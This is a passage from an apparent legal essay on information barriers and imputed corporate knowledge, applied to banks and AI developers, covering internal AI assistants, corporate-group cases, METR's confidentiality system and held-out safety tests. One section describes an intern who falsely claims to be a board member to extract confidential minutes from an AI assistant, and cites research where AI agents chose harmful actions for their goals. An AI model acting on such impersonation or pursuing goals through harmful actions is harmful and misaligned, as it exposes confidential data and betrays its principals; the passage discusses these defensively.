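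Ferreira, Matos and Pires (2017), in *Asset Management Within Commercial Banking Groups*, found that bank-affiliated funds around the world underperformed independent ones by 0.92 percentage points a year. The shortfall was larger in funds that held more shares than usual in the bank's borrowers. If loan officers were passing on useful tips, those funds should have done better. They think the fund managers were supporting the lending side's clients at their own investors' expense, a conflict that an information barrier does little to prevent. The results in *Bank dependence in emerging countries* also differ from the American pattern, since funds affiliated with lending banks held fewer shares in the banks' foreign borrowers than other funds did.

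The evidence of leaks is strongest for banks that trade with their own money on news about their own borrowers. Their traders have an obvious reason to want confidential information, as does an engineer who could copy a partner's design, so a developer guarding an outsider's secrets should take the bank studies seriously. A product team with a launch date to meet has much less reason to look for a report about dangerous drug doses and may prefer not to know about it, so a barrier around bad news may hold better than a bank's.

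### How information gets across

Shared databases are the simplest way for confidential information to cross a barrier. A company cannot restrict data until it knows where all the copies are, and the SEC's complaint against Virtu covered a backup database as well as the one in daily use. Alston & Bird recommend mapping where confidential data sits, giving each role only the access it needs, and routinely reviewing the access logs. Staff need individual accounts so that the company can use those logs to compare who opened a file with who was allowed to. According to the legal news site JD Supra, some firms in the SEC staff's 2012 review made this comparison and also checked who held key cards for sensitive areas.

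Above-the-wall staff are harder to deal with because they need access to both sides of the barrier. Haselmann and colleagues point to risk managers, whom German and European rules require to oversee a bank's lending and trading together. Suppose the trading desk has bet against a company's shares, and the loan officers learn that the company is about to announce good news. A risk manager may cut the desk's limit for those shares without giving a reason, and the trader can infer why. The trading records fit this account. Banks that had bet against a borrower bought its shares back before good news, and banks that owned a borrower's shares sold them before bad news. Haselmann and colleagues accept that direct conversations could have produced the same pattern.

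A company can control this by keeping a short, named list of above-the-wall staff and barring them from decisions in which they might use what they have read. It can also change limits only on fixed dates, which makes the signal harder to read but slows the response to a real danger. The useful records are the dated list, a log of what each person opened, and minutes showing who took part in each decision. If a developer keeps such records for its safety reports, they also help a claimant, because the log that shows the product team never opened the report may show that the chief executive did.

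People take information with them when they change teams, which was a large part of KPMG's difficulty in the Brunei case. A company can close a person's old accounts on the day of the move and keep the person off related work for a period. It can prove this by matching the personnel record of the transfer with the date access ended, but no control can make people forget what they know. If a red-teamer joins the product team on 5 March, two days after the safety team finds the dosing problem, the only effective precaution is to keep her away from the release, even though she may be the person best able to stop it.

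Bonuses tied to another unit's results give people a reason to get around the barrier. Tuch notes that trading with the bank's own money was a key source of revenue for financial conglomerates, which created incentives that worked against their barriers. The leaks that Massa and Rehman detected were mostly in poorly performing funds, which had the most to gain from a tip. The remedy is a bonus formula that leaves out the other unit's results, similar to the rule that a screened lawyer gets no share of the fee. The company keeps the formula and the payroll records as evidence. This is difficult for a developer that pays its staff partly in shares, since every shareholder gains when the product sells.

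Informal talk leaves the least evidence. The judge in the Robson Rhodes case thought the idea of a leak at social events was fanciful, but the finding about funds near their banks suggests that he may have underestimated the risk, at least where there is money to be made. According to the law firm Proskauer, SEC staff in the 2012 review were concerned about how much contact people with confidential information had with other groups inside and outside their firms.

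Companies can separate offices, train staff and have a compliance officer attend when the two sides have to meet. The officer's notes record what they discussed. A chaperoning rule works only if the company enforces it. The trade magazine CCBJ reports that the broker-dealer Janney Montgomery Scott allowed only compliance staff to chaperone meetings between its bankers and its research staff. The SEC said that Janney had sometimes failed to enforce this policy, among other lapses, and Janney paid $850,000 to settle without admitting the findings. Notes also cover only arranged meetings. For informal conversations, a company has little to rely on beyond signed statements from its staff, and perhaps a test like Tuch's if a leak would have a measurable effect.

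### AI assistants that search every department

Many companies now give employees an AI assistant that answers questions from internal documents. *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that has connected such a tool to its live databases and rejected proposals to limit what it can read. An intern tells the assistant he is a board member preparing for a meeting and asks about acquisition targets. The assistant gives him the list from earlier board minutes.

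Most workplace AI assistants use retrieval, which means that software searches the company's files and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. If the search ignores the employee's permissions, a product manager who asks whether the new model is ready for medical users could receive a summary of the safety team's report. She has not broken the firewall policy and may not realise that she has read anything confidential, but she now has actual knowledge of the problem the report describes.

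A company may also train the model itself on internal data, such as employees' messages, and the model may later repeat that material, possibly word for word. File permissions can't prevent this, because the information is now part of the model. Norris and colleagues warn that removing it can be difficult, so the company should check the data before training. A cautious developer would restrict such a model to people entitled to see all of its training data.

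AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, add a risk because companies give them access to internal systems. An agent drafting release notes might read the safety team's folder and post a summary where the product team can see it. Norris and colleagues also point to research in which AI agents chose harmful actions to pursue their goals, much as a disloyal employee might.

Their main recommendation is that an assistant should show employees only what they could already open themselves. The system must take the employee's identity from the login, because anyone can falsely claim in a prompt to be on the board. They also want a person to approve certain actions by AI agents before the actions take effect or information is shared. To prove that these controls worked, a company would need a log of each question, the account that asked it, the passages retrieved and the answer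 given. It could also plant an invented but distinctive fact on one side of the barrier and regularly ask the assistant about it from the other side.

An assistant that searches everything could also have helped in variant C. Someone preparing the release might have asked it about known problems with medical questions and received all three teams' facts. Workplace assistants reduce the effort that counts under Diamantis's test, so a developer that had one and kept the three teams' files out of it would find it harder to argue that the danger was too difficult to spot.

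### Warnings that do not arrive

A barrier stops useful information as well as harmful information. If a bank's loan officers learn that a borrower is about to fail, a perfect barrier keeps that warning from the trading desk, which may go on holding the borrower's shares. This is why banking rules require risk managers who can see both sides. Haselmann and colleagues describe a basic conflict between those rules, which are meant to keep banks solvent, and the rules against insider dealing.

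In variant A, the barrier worked perfectly for a week, and the developer then released a dangerous model. Barriers are also likely to cause less dramatic problems. Engineers may spend days looking for a fault that another team has already explained, and testers may never learn whether anyone fixed what they found. The bank studies provide little evidence about such problems because they look for leaks, which can show up as profitable trades. An undelivered warning leaves no comparable record, so a company that measures only leaks will tend to overestimate how well its barrier works.

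An unexplained hold on the release, the developer's equivalent of a trading ban, would avoid the worst of these problems. At a bank, a trading ban leaks information by hinting at the reason for it. In variant A, such a hint would harm no outsider, and it would be better if the product team did guess the reason.

The developer also needs a way to let the details through. Alston & Bird say an effective barrier typically requires a procedure for documenting and approving exceptions. For a safety team, this would mean naming someone who can lift the barrier within hours, and recording each request, the time and the answer. A request on 3 March might have prevented the release. If an executive had refused it, the record of the refusal would be some of the best evidence a customer could have.

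## Separate companies with the same owner, directors or staff

In variant D, the people who found the dangerous doses work for a sister company of the one that released the model. They are not the releasing company's agents, so their knowledge is normally imputed only to their own employer.

Unlike a firewall policy, setting up a second company creates another legal person with knowledge of its own. Common ownership does not merge the two, and the law does not treat a parent as knowing everything its subsidiaries know just because it owns their shares. But companies in a group often share directors, managers and staff, who remember in one job what they learned in the other. Disputes tend to be about whether knowledge that such a person gained at one company is imputed to the other.

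### The English rule on shared officers

*Corporate groups, common officers and the relevance of 'capacity'* (Mackie, 2020) considers a parent company's directors, managers and company secretaries who also sit on a subsidiary's board. Under the general English rule, the parent is not treated as knowing what these people learn while acting as the subsidiary's directors. They are agents of both companies, but they learn it while working for the subsidiary.

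The exceptions are narrow. In *Belmont Finance v Williams Furniture (No 2)* (1980), a parent and its subsidiary had the same chairman and secretary, who both knew that a planned deal would illegally finance the purchase of another group company's shares. The Court of Appeal held that an officer who knows his company is about to enter an illegal transaction must tell its board. It treated both companies as knowing what the two officers knew, without requiring proof that they had told anyone. Mackie reads this exception as covering illegality in a proposed transaction, but not dangers in the way a subsidiary runs its business.

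In *El Ajou v Dollar Land Holdings* (1994), a director of two unrelated companies had learned of a fraud through one of them, and the other received some of the proceeds. One of the appeal judges said that a director's knowledge passes from the first company to the second only if he owes the first a duty to communicate it and the second a duty to receive it. Mackie finds it hard to say where a duty to communicate knowledge to a parent company would come from. English law does not oblige directors to tell shareholders, including a parent, about incidents in the ordinary course of management. Telling the parent could even harm the subsidiary, if the news exposed the parent to claims that weakened the whole group.

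The second company in *El Ajou* still lost, because the shared director had managed and controlled its part in the transaction. That made him its "directing mind and will" for that purpose, and on this approach it did not matter where he had learned of the fraud. Mackie points out that a parent can easily avoid this result by giving risky functions to someone who does not sit on the subsidiary's board.

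American courts protect companies less from imputation. Mackie cites the treatise *Blumberg on Corporate Groups*, which concludes that these courts have "readily" attributed what an officer learned at one group company to another that the officer also serves. This fits DeMott's finding that most American courts give little weight to where an agent learned a fact.

### Mackie's proposal

Mackie objects that the English rule ignores why companies share officers. He draws on research by sociologists and management theorists on people who sit on the boards of two organisations, such as a bank and a manufacturer. One of them, John Scott, thought shared directors created a "network of communication" between companies. Others argued that a shared director also filters information, because she knows what her first company needs. Most of this research concerns unrelated organisations, and Mackie extends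 it to corporate groups by analogy.

There is less direct evidence about groups. In a 2013 survey by the accountancy firm Deloitte, 65% of the 37 partners who responded said that their global clients shared directors with their subsidiaries. An experienced director told Deloitte for a later report that shared directors normally have to report significant matters to the parent. Some English judges have drawn the same conclusion. In *Ngcobo v Thor Chemicals* (1995), the judge held that a holding company knew about its subsidiary's dealings with the health and safety regulator because the two companies shared directors.

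When a parent company puts its finance chief on a subsidiary's board, it learns about the subsidiary's profits and problems. Under the general rule, the parent can act on both and still deny in court that it knew of the problems. Mackie thinks this encourages a culture of "don't ask, don't tell". He proposes that courts consider what the information is about, regardless of which job the officer was doing when she learned it. A court could attribute the information to the parent if it concerns the parent's "affairs". These would include the parent's profits, losses, goodwill and assets, such as its shares in the subsidiary. The test would apply to claims for wrongs such as negligence and to statutes that depend on knowledge, but not to the making of contracts.

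Suppose drums of chemicals are leaking into the ground at a subsidiary's site, and a director of both the subsidiary and its parent hears about it at the subsidiary's meeting. Several UK environmental statutes penalise anyone who "knowingly permits" pollution. Under Mackie's test, a court could treat the parent as knowing about the leak, and so hold it liable for failing to use its power to stop the pollution. He argues that this respects the separation between the companies, because the parent knows through its own officer and not through its shareholding.

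The weak point is the definition of "affairs". Almost anything serious that happens at an important subsidiary affects the value of the parent's shares, so the test could attribute nearly everything the shared officer knows. Mackie would let the final decision depend on the type of claim, which leaves judges a lot to settle. Companies might also respond by sharing fewer officers, though he doubts it, because a subsidiary needs directors anyway and they are a cheap source of information. That seems right for a parent that wants to control its subsidiary, but less so for one that mainly wants to avoid hearing about a particular danger.

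### UnitedHealth's firewall

Outsiders who give secrets to one sister company and compete with another may also worry that the companies will share them. In *United States v. UnitedHealth Group* (2022), a federal judge had to predict whether a firewall would prevent such sharing.

UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest commercial health insurer in the United States, and Optum, which sells data and other services to UnitedHealthcare and its rivals. In 2021 the group agreed to pay about $13 billion for Change Healthcare, which ran the country's largest electronic clearinghouse for medical claims. Just over half of all commercial claims passed through the clearinghouse, and Change had permission to use about half of the data from those claims for other purposes. Claims data can reveal an insurer's discounts and its rules for deciding what to pay.

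The government sued to stop the purchase, partly because it thought Optum would share rival insurers' data, or insights drawn from it, with UnitedHealthcare. It argued that rivals would then innovate less because they would expect UnitedHealthcare to copy their ideas, and that competition would suffer. The government had to prove that this was likely, not merely possible.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022), the group had a general antitrust policy, in place since 2007, that instructed staff to avoid passing information between one of its businesses and that business's competitors. In May 2022, three months after the government sued, the group issued a firewall policy written for the purchase. Staff could not disclose an outside customer's competitively sensitive information to a group business that competed with that customer,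 or use it for that business's benefit. They could open the information only if their jobs required it, and the group had to store it separately. The government objected that the group could amend or repeal the policy. The judge accepted that this was possible in theory but thought the group had good reasons to keep the policy.

Those reasons were mainly financial. Optum had earned about $63 billion from customers outside the group in the previous year. Three of the five largest outside customers of its data business were among UnitedHealthcare's biggest competitors, and the judge found that misusing their data would put all of Optum's outside revenue at risk. One of the government's economists argued that the cost would be negligible because customers would never find out. The judge called this speculation. He agreed that a group tries to maximise its total profit, even at one subsidiary's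 expense, but thought keeping rivals as customers might be the best way to do so.

He also gave weight to Optum's past conduct. Optum already held much of the same kind of data, and the trial produced no evidence that it had ever passed any to UnitedHealthcare. The group's chief privacy officer testified that many employees would resign if told to share it. The government called no rival insurers to criticise the firewalls. The judge allowed the purchase, but required the group to sell Change's software for checking claims.

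The clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depended heavily on executives saying they knew of no breach, and leaks of this kind seldom leave a trace. ProPublica criticised the judge for discounting the group's own documents. In January 2020 the consultancy McKinsey had told the group that it could use Change's data to "optimize benefit design" for UnitedHealthcare, and the group's deal team took up the idea when it presented the purchase to the chief executive. An internal document included a warning that some of these uses could raise antitrust concerns. The judge found that the documents the government relied on did not show an intention to give UnitedHealthcare intelligence about its rivals.

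ProPublica also cited a 2008 investigation by New York's attorney general into the data business that later became part of Optum. He found that the business had let insurers manipulate a database used to set payments to patients, and that UnitedHealth had taken part directly. This makes the executives' testimony about the company's culture harder to accept without question, although nobody had breached a firewall.

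The National Law Review read the decision as suggesting that firewalls and an active compliance programme would probably answer similar objections to future mergers. That may be true in merger cases, where the government has to prove that misuse is likely. But KPMG had to satisfy the court that there was no real risk of a leak from the Brunei project, and the evidence that helped UnitedHealth might well have failed that test.

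The judge did not decide what knowledge the law would attribute to UnitedHealthcare. His reasoning about incentives is also of little use to a developer that keeps bad news within one team. Optum's customers could punish it for letting information through the barrier, but a developer's customers do not know that a safety report exists, so they cannot punish the developer for keeping it from the product team.

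### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Scale AI prepared training data for several leading AI developers, so its staff could learn a lot about what those developers were working on. In June 2025 Meta, which competed with many of them, took a 49% stake in Scale and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board.

Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, promised on Scale's behalf that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or its customers' confidential information. Meta would remain a customer and face the same restrictions as the others. Wang would have no part in Scale's daily operations and, like any other director, would have to protect its confidential information. Scale's rules also provided for directors to recuse themselves from discussions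 that might expose them to information they should not have.

These are sensible rules for a director, but they cannot erase what Wang had already learned as Scale's chief executive. An American court would probably not impute that information to Meta, because he still owed Scale a duty to keep it confidential. Scale's customers still had reason to fear that Meta would use the information, whether or not the law treated Meta as knowing it.

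Customers moved to leave Scale without waiting for evidence of a leak. Within days of Meta's investment, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end the relationship. OpenAI also said it was winding down its work with Scale, though it had started before Meta invested. The departures support the UnitedHealth judge's view that customers will leave a supplier they no longer trust. They also suggest that a written promise may not be enough to keep customers once a competitor owns nearly half of the supplier and employs its founder.

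### What cloud providers learn from the developers they fund

The largest cloud providers also invest in AI developers, which then spend much of the money renting the providers' computers. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer-protection agency, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using internal documents the companies had to hand over.

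The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that the cloud providers could learn about their partners' models, development methods, chip designs, finances, and customer usage and revenue, though the details varied between partnerships. Contracts required the developer to supply some of this information, and some came from regular meetings or from monitoring the developer's use of the cloud. The agreements might also let the partners place engineers in each other's companies. All three cloud providers were building AI products that might compete with their partners' products, and one noted that its partner felt threatened by it.

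Reid Hoffman served on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years. Microsoft later had an observer at OpenAI's board meetings but gave up that seat in 2024.

At least one cloud provider said publicly that one team decided to invest in an AI developer and a separate team negotiated the developer's spending on cloud services. FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two decisions as linked. One company listed the prospect of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnership. So the teams may have been formally separate while working towards the same deal. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

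If a contract requires the developer to send test results to its investor, the investor can learn of a danger directly from those results, without a shared director. It could not then easily rely on its minority stake to deny that it knew. A promise of confidentiality would limit what the investor could do with the results, but it would still have received them.

It is less clear whether knowledge of the danger is imputed to an investor whose engineer learns of it while working in the developer's offices. She may owe the developer a duty not to tell the investor. If so, the exception for an outsider's confidence would probably prevent imputation, even though she would still remember the danger when she returned to work at the investor.

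### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's structure since its reorganisation in October 2025 is closer to the parent and subsidiary in Mackie's article. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group, and appoints its directors. At the time of the reorganisation, all of the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter also sat on the Group's board. Kolter, a computer scientist, chaired the Foundation's safety and security committee. Under conditions set by Delaware's attorney general, he could attend the Group's board meetings as an observer, and his committee could stop the release of a model.

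The people who test OpenAI's models work for the business, so their findings would normally be imputed to the Group. The shared directors matter more to what the Foundation knows. Under the general English rule, it could argue that these directors learned of a danger as directors of the Group, so their knowledge should not be imputed to the Foundation. That argument would be unattractive here, because the Foundation's committee exists to review safety and needs this information to do so. The Foundation is also an American organisation, and American courts give less weight to which board a director was serving when he learned something.

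### What Google knew about Character.AI

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the possibility that Google knew of a danger in another company's product because it had studied the technology before that company's founders left Google. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. In November 2021 they left to found Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, let people talk to invented characters.

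In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old user of Character Technologies' service, took his own life. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Before the suit, Google had supplied the company with computing services, agreed a $2.7 billion deal in August 2024 to license its model, and rehired both founders.

One of Garcia's claims was that Google had aided and abetted the wrong. This requires actual knowledge, so recklessness is not enough. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) allowed the claim to proceed. Garcia alleged that Google's employees had researched the dangers of its models, that internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects and that Character.AI was built on LaMDA. The judge, who had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true, held that they could support an inference that Google actually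 knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

Her reasoning did not depend on what the founders knew. They were not working for Google when Sewell died, so ordinary imputation would not have attributed to Google what they had learned at their new company. *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Google's statement to Law360 that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate". That is a good answer to a claim based on what Character Technologies knew, but not to one based on Google's own research.

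The inference was still open to challenge. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider what Google had done about the problem after 2021, or how Character Technologies had changed the technology. Google might have believed that either company had dealt with the danger. A company can know that an early model is unsafe without knowing that a later product based on it is unsafe. No court decided the matter, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

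### Variant D

Suppose first that the safety company and the company that released the model share a parent but no staff. If nobody passed on the test result, the releasing company did not know about the dangerous doses on 10 March. The parent did not know either, unless somebody had reported to it. A customer could argue that the releasing company should have asked its sister company for any test results. That argument would help a claim for negligence, but not a claim that requires actual knowledge.

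This assumes that the safety company was testing the model for its own purposes, which would be unusual. If the releasing company had engaged it to do the testing, the safety company might be the releasing company's agent, depending on whether it was acting on that company's behalf and under its control. If it was, the result would be much the same as in variant A, and setting up a second company would have achieved little.

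Courts can also disregard the separation between companies, but seldom do. Under the Florida test described in the Garcia order, the owner must have dominated the company so completely that it had no real independent existence, and must have used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose that caused the injury. An ordinary subsidiary would not meet this test, but it might cover a safety company that has no customers or budget of its own and was created only to keep test results from the people selling the model.

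Suppose a manager works for both companies and learned of the result at the safety company on 3 March. In the United States, her knowledge probably counts as the releasing company's if it is material to her job there. The knowledge would be material if she approves releases, but not if she only runs payroll.

The releasing company could reply that she owed the safety company a duty of confidentiality. This argument is stronger than in variant A, because the safety company is a separate legal person and can have secrets of its own. A court would probably ask whom the confidentiality protected. If the safety company had promised confidentiality to its own client, the exception for an outsider's confidence might apply. But if the parent had imposed the duty on both companies and could easily lift it, a judge would have good reason to treat it like an internal firewall.

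An English court would start from the rule that the releasing company does not know what the manager learned at the safety company. But if she controlled the release, she would probably be the releasing company's directing mind for that purpose, and *El Ajou* suggests that the company would then know what she knew. Mackie designed his test for a parent and its subsidiary. If a court extended the test to sister companies, it could attribute her knowledge to the releasing company even if somebody else approved the release, because a danger in the company's own product is clearly part of its affairs.

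A shared bonus pool does not by itself impute one company's knowledge to another. The companies remain separate, and earning a bonus from a company's sales does not make someone its agent. The pool matters mainly as evidence. If the safety company's staff earn more when the model is released on time, they have a reason to keep quiet about the doses. The pool also makes the safety company look less independent, which would help a customer who argued that it was really working for the releasing company. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge could point to Optum's outside customers as a reason for its staff to respect the firewall. Safety company staff who depend on a sister company's sales have no such reason.

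The releasing company is in the weakest position if it shares both a manager and a bonus pool with the safety company. If it had agreed to a bonus that rewarded the manager for keeping quiet, it could not escape imputation by arguing that she did so for her own benefit. The same applied to DeMott's museum buyer, whose agent kept quiet to save his commission. If the manager thought the model was very probably dangerous and put off reading the report until the bonuses were paid, the customer could also accuse her of wilful blindness.

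## Barriers inside AI developers for partners' secrets and held-out tests

In variant B, another company found that the new model gave dangerous drug doses and told the safety team in confidence. AI developers and the organisations that test their models often hold outsiders' secrets like this one, and some have published how they protect them. Developers also use barriers to hide test questions, including ones they wrote themselves, from the people who train a model.

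### METR's confidentiality system

One of the most detailed accounts comes from METR, an outside research organisation that tests developers' AI models for dangerous abilities. AI companies sometimes let it use unreleased models, so it has to protect the secrets of competing companies. Its account describes the measures in force on 17 February 2026.

METR assigns information about models, its funding, its policy work and its relationships with developers to six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know what an unreleased model can do, when METR is evaluating it and which company made it. More staff can see METR's own methods and test tasks, and METR eventually publishes much of this material.

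METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff call its developer the "playful-panda lab". They use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, so they don't have to remember who else is in the room. Only researchers on the evaluation can prompt the model or read its answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's code. Documents and Slack channels are prefixed with their confidentiality level. Staff cannot share a document outside METR without explicitly marking it for that purpose.

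Much of the policy is about small mistakes. The title of a meeting may appear on the display outside the room, or a researcher may bet on a prediction market about something she knows from work. A truthful denial can also reveal a secret. If a researcher confirms that METR has no access to one company's new model but refuses to comment on another's, the listener can guess that METR has access to the second. New staff practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one training. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them.

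METR can cite annual security tests and audits, periodic reviews of who has access, and a SOC 2 Type I certification as evidence that the system works. For a Type I certification, an auditor examines whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed on a particular date; for a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months. A developer may learn more from the log of slips than from the certificate, because a log that stayed empty for a year would be hard to believe.

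These measures keep one developer's secrets from its rivals and the public, but they do not stop METR from telling a developer about dangers in its own model. Once METR reports a danger to the developer's safety team, the developer normally counts as knowing of it, unless METR had made the team promise to keep the report from the rest of the company.

### Held-out tests

A model can score well on a safety test because its training data included the questions. To prevent this, developers hold out some tests by keeping the questions from the people who train the model.

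Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, a guide for other developers last updated in November 2024, distinguishes tests that track a model's progress during training from "assurance evaluations". A group outside the model development team runs the assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone, and strictly controls the test data. Only "high-level insights" go back into training. Google also advises keeping the test questions out of the training data for classifiers, models that sort content into categories such as safe and unsafe.

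Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the same practice for a released model. The evaluators gave the model team their high-level findings but withheld the prompts, both to keep the results useful for making decisions and to prevent overfitting, in which training improves a model's score on particular questions without making it safer in general. The Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed the results and made the release decisions.

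The firewall in variant A kept the safety team's result from the people who released the model. Google DeepMind's barrier kept the questions from the people who trained the model, but the people who decided on its release saw the results.

Some later cards give less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) both state that specialist red teams outside model development pass high-level findings to the model team. The 2026 card places those red teams in Google's Trust & Safety organisation. Neither card repeats the sentence about holding back prompts, but this is not evidence that Google has changed its practice, and the 2026 card refers readers to an earlier one for its evaluation approach. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises the methods in that newer model's card as the usual mix of evaluations, red teaming and safety reviews.

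These are the company's own statements, and a developer could offer better evidence. It could log everyone who opens the question file, or put a unique string of characters in the file and check later whether the model can reproduce it. It could also have the evaluators write new questions of the same difficulty. If the model does much better on the old questions, they have probably leaked into its training.

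When an outside organisation owns the test, it also has to worry that the developer will see the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that previously either the evaluator had to hand over its questions or the developer had to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a rival could copy. In August 2026 Google announced a pilot in which a Gemini Flash Lite model was tested on confidential questions inside a protected computing environment, which hid the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators. Google's partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks.

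Evaluators previously relied on contracts and the developer's promise not to log their prompts. In the pilot, they could check cryptographic evidence that the prompts had stayed private. This evidence is much better assurance than a policy, but the protected environment ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators still had to place some trust in a product sold by the company they were testing.

### Classified tests and unreleased research

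When red-teaming is classified, the government controls the barrier rather than the developer. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose specialists test whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The specialists' questions might themselves reveal weapons secrets, so the government can restrict the questions and the model's detailed answers to people who have a security clearance and need them for their work. The developer's other staff, possibly including its chief executive, may receive only an unclassified conclusion, such as that the model needs a stronger filter.

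Employees have a strong reason to comply, because disclosing classified information can be a crime. Outsiders can do little to check whether they do, since much of the evidence is secret too. Isaac and colleagues think double-blind testing is particularly important for sensitive evaluations like those government bodies run.

A cleared employee owes her duty of secrecy to the government, and her employer cannot release her from it, so a court would be unlikely to impute her knowledge of classified details to the developer. But she is free to pass on an unclassified warning that the model is dangerous, so her knowledge of that warning is imputed to the developer in the ordinary way.

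Developers also restrict their own unreleased research, such as a new training method, to the staff working on it. This limits what engineers can take with them when they move to rival companies, as they often do. Developers publish little about how well these restrictions work, but they have a legal reason to keep good records. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and a log of who had access helps to prove that. The restrictions don't affect imputation, because the secret is the developer's own. If the research team discovers that its new method makes models more likely to deceive users, the developer is treated as knowing this.

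### Business customers' data

Businesses send AI developers their contracts, source code and customer records, and they do not want this data to appear in a product their competitors use. Developers commonly promise in their business terms not to train models on it without permission. The barrier has to keep the data from the teams that train models and design products, but let support staff and people investigating misuse see it.

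Whether Google may train on a prompt can depend on which service the user sent it through. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists data from users of Google's products among the model's training sources, subject to Google's terms, the policies of particular services and users' settings. Google offers the model through a consumer app, developer tools and its cloud business, and the card refers to separate terms for the last two. Google therefore has to keep a record of the originating service attached to the prompt each time it copies the data, which is the step where Virtu's barrier may have failed.

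A published policy or model card is weak evidence that the barrier works. A business customer can ask for a Type II audit report, or for the right to inspect the log of who opened its files. The customer can also plant an invented fact in its own data and check whether the developer's models repeat it, but a model may not repeat something it was trained on, so a negative result proves little.

When a customer sends a support engineer a confidential file, the customer is entitled to keep most of its contents within the support team, so the exception for an outsider's confidence should stop those contents from counting as the developer's knowledge. But suppose a hospital sends the file because the developer's model has been giving its patients the wrong doses. The hospital wants its patients' names kept private, and it presumably wants the fault fixed, so confidentiality gives the engineer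 no reason to hide the fault from colleagues.

### A new hire with a former employer's secrets

An engineer who moves to a new developer remembers her old employer's secrets and may also have them on her laptop. The law does not generally impute them to the new employer, because she owes the old one a duty to keep them confidential. But using them is still a wrong. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company is liable if it acquires a secret that it knows, or has reason to know, was obtained improperly. It is also liable if it uses a secret without consent when it knows, or has reason to know, that the secret came through a breach of confidence. An employer may also be vicariously liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if no manager knew.

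Suppose the developer hires an engineer who knows a rival's unpublished method for training models on medical questions. If she keeps the method to herself, the developer hasn't acquired it and has done nothing wrong. If she tells her new manager about it and asks him to keep quiet about where it came from, he has good reason to know she is breaking a promise. His knowledge counts as the developer's, because he owes the rival no duty to hide it from his employer. If she builds the method into the model without telling anyone, there may be no knowledge to impute, but the developer could still be vicariously liable for what she did at work.

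In *xAI v. OpenAI*, filed in September 2025, Elon Musk's AI company alleged that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, when they left for jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026), she found that xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal secrets, or that the former employees had used them once they were at OpenAI. She also rejected vicarious liability. Schrager reported in the *Daily Journal* that the employees were not yet working for OpenAI at the time of the alleged misappropriation.

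xAI's new complaint focused on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted secrets behind its Grok 4 model because OpenAI was "lagging" in training techniques that Li understood. Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to amend. Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reported her reasons. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Asking candidates about their previous work is routine, and treating it as an invitation to leak could expose employers to liability whenever they did it.

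So a claimant has to connect the recruiting company itself to the wrongdoing, for example by alleging facts which suggest that the company encouraged the disclosure, that its staff knew about it, or that an employee used the secret on the job. It is not enough to show that a recruit had secrets and that the company would have liked to have them.

Lin's point about what the engineers knew limits the protection an information barrier could give. An engineer who recognises a slide in a candidate's presentation as a rival's confidential material learns this while recruiting for his employer, so his knowledge probably counts as his employer's. Keeping his notes from the research team would not change that, but it is still worth doing because it would help to prove that nobody used the secret.

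The ruling is also narrow because Lin was deciding only whether xAI had alleged enough, not whether Li had taken anything. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI is suing him separately. *AI secrets*, from heise online, also mentions an FBI investigation. OpenAI has said Li never worked for it, so the June ruling does not settle how a court would treat a recruit who joined and then used the secrets at work.

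Even a claimant who got further might struggle to prove that its secret was used. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how anyone could show that a particular stolen file or method had shaped a frontier model. That difficulty favours the hiring company, but also makes it hard for an honest company to prove its innocence. A careful developer would therefore tell the engineer in writing to bring no files, keep her off the most closely related project for a time, and keep dated records of how its own team developed the method.

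### Why a held-out test is not a legal shield

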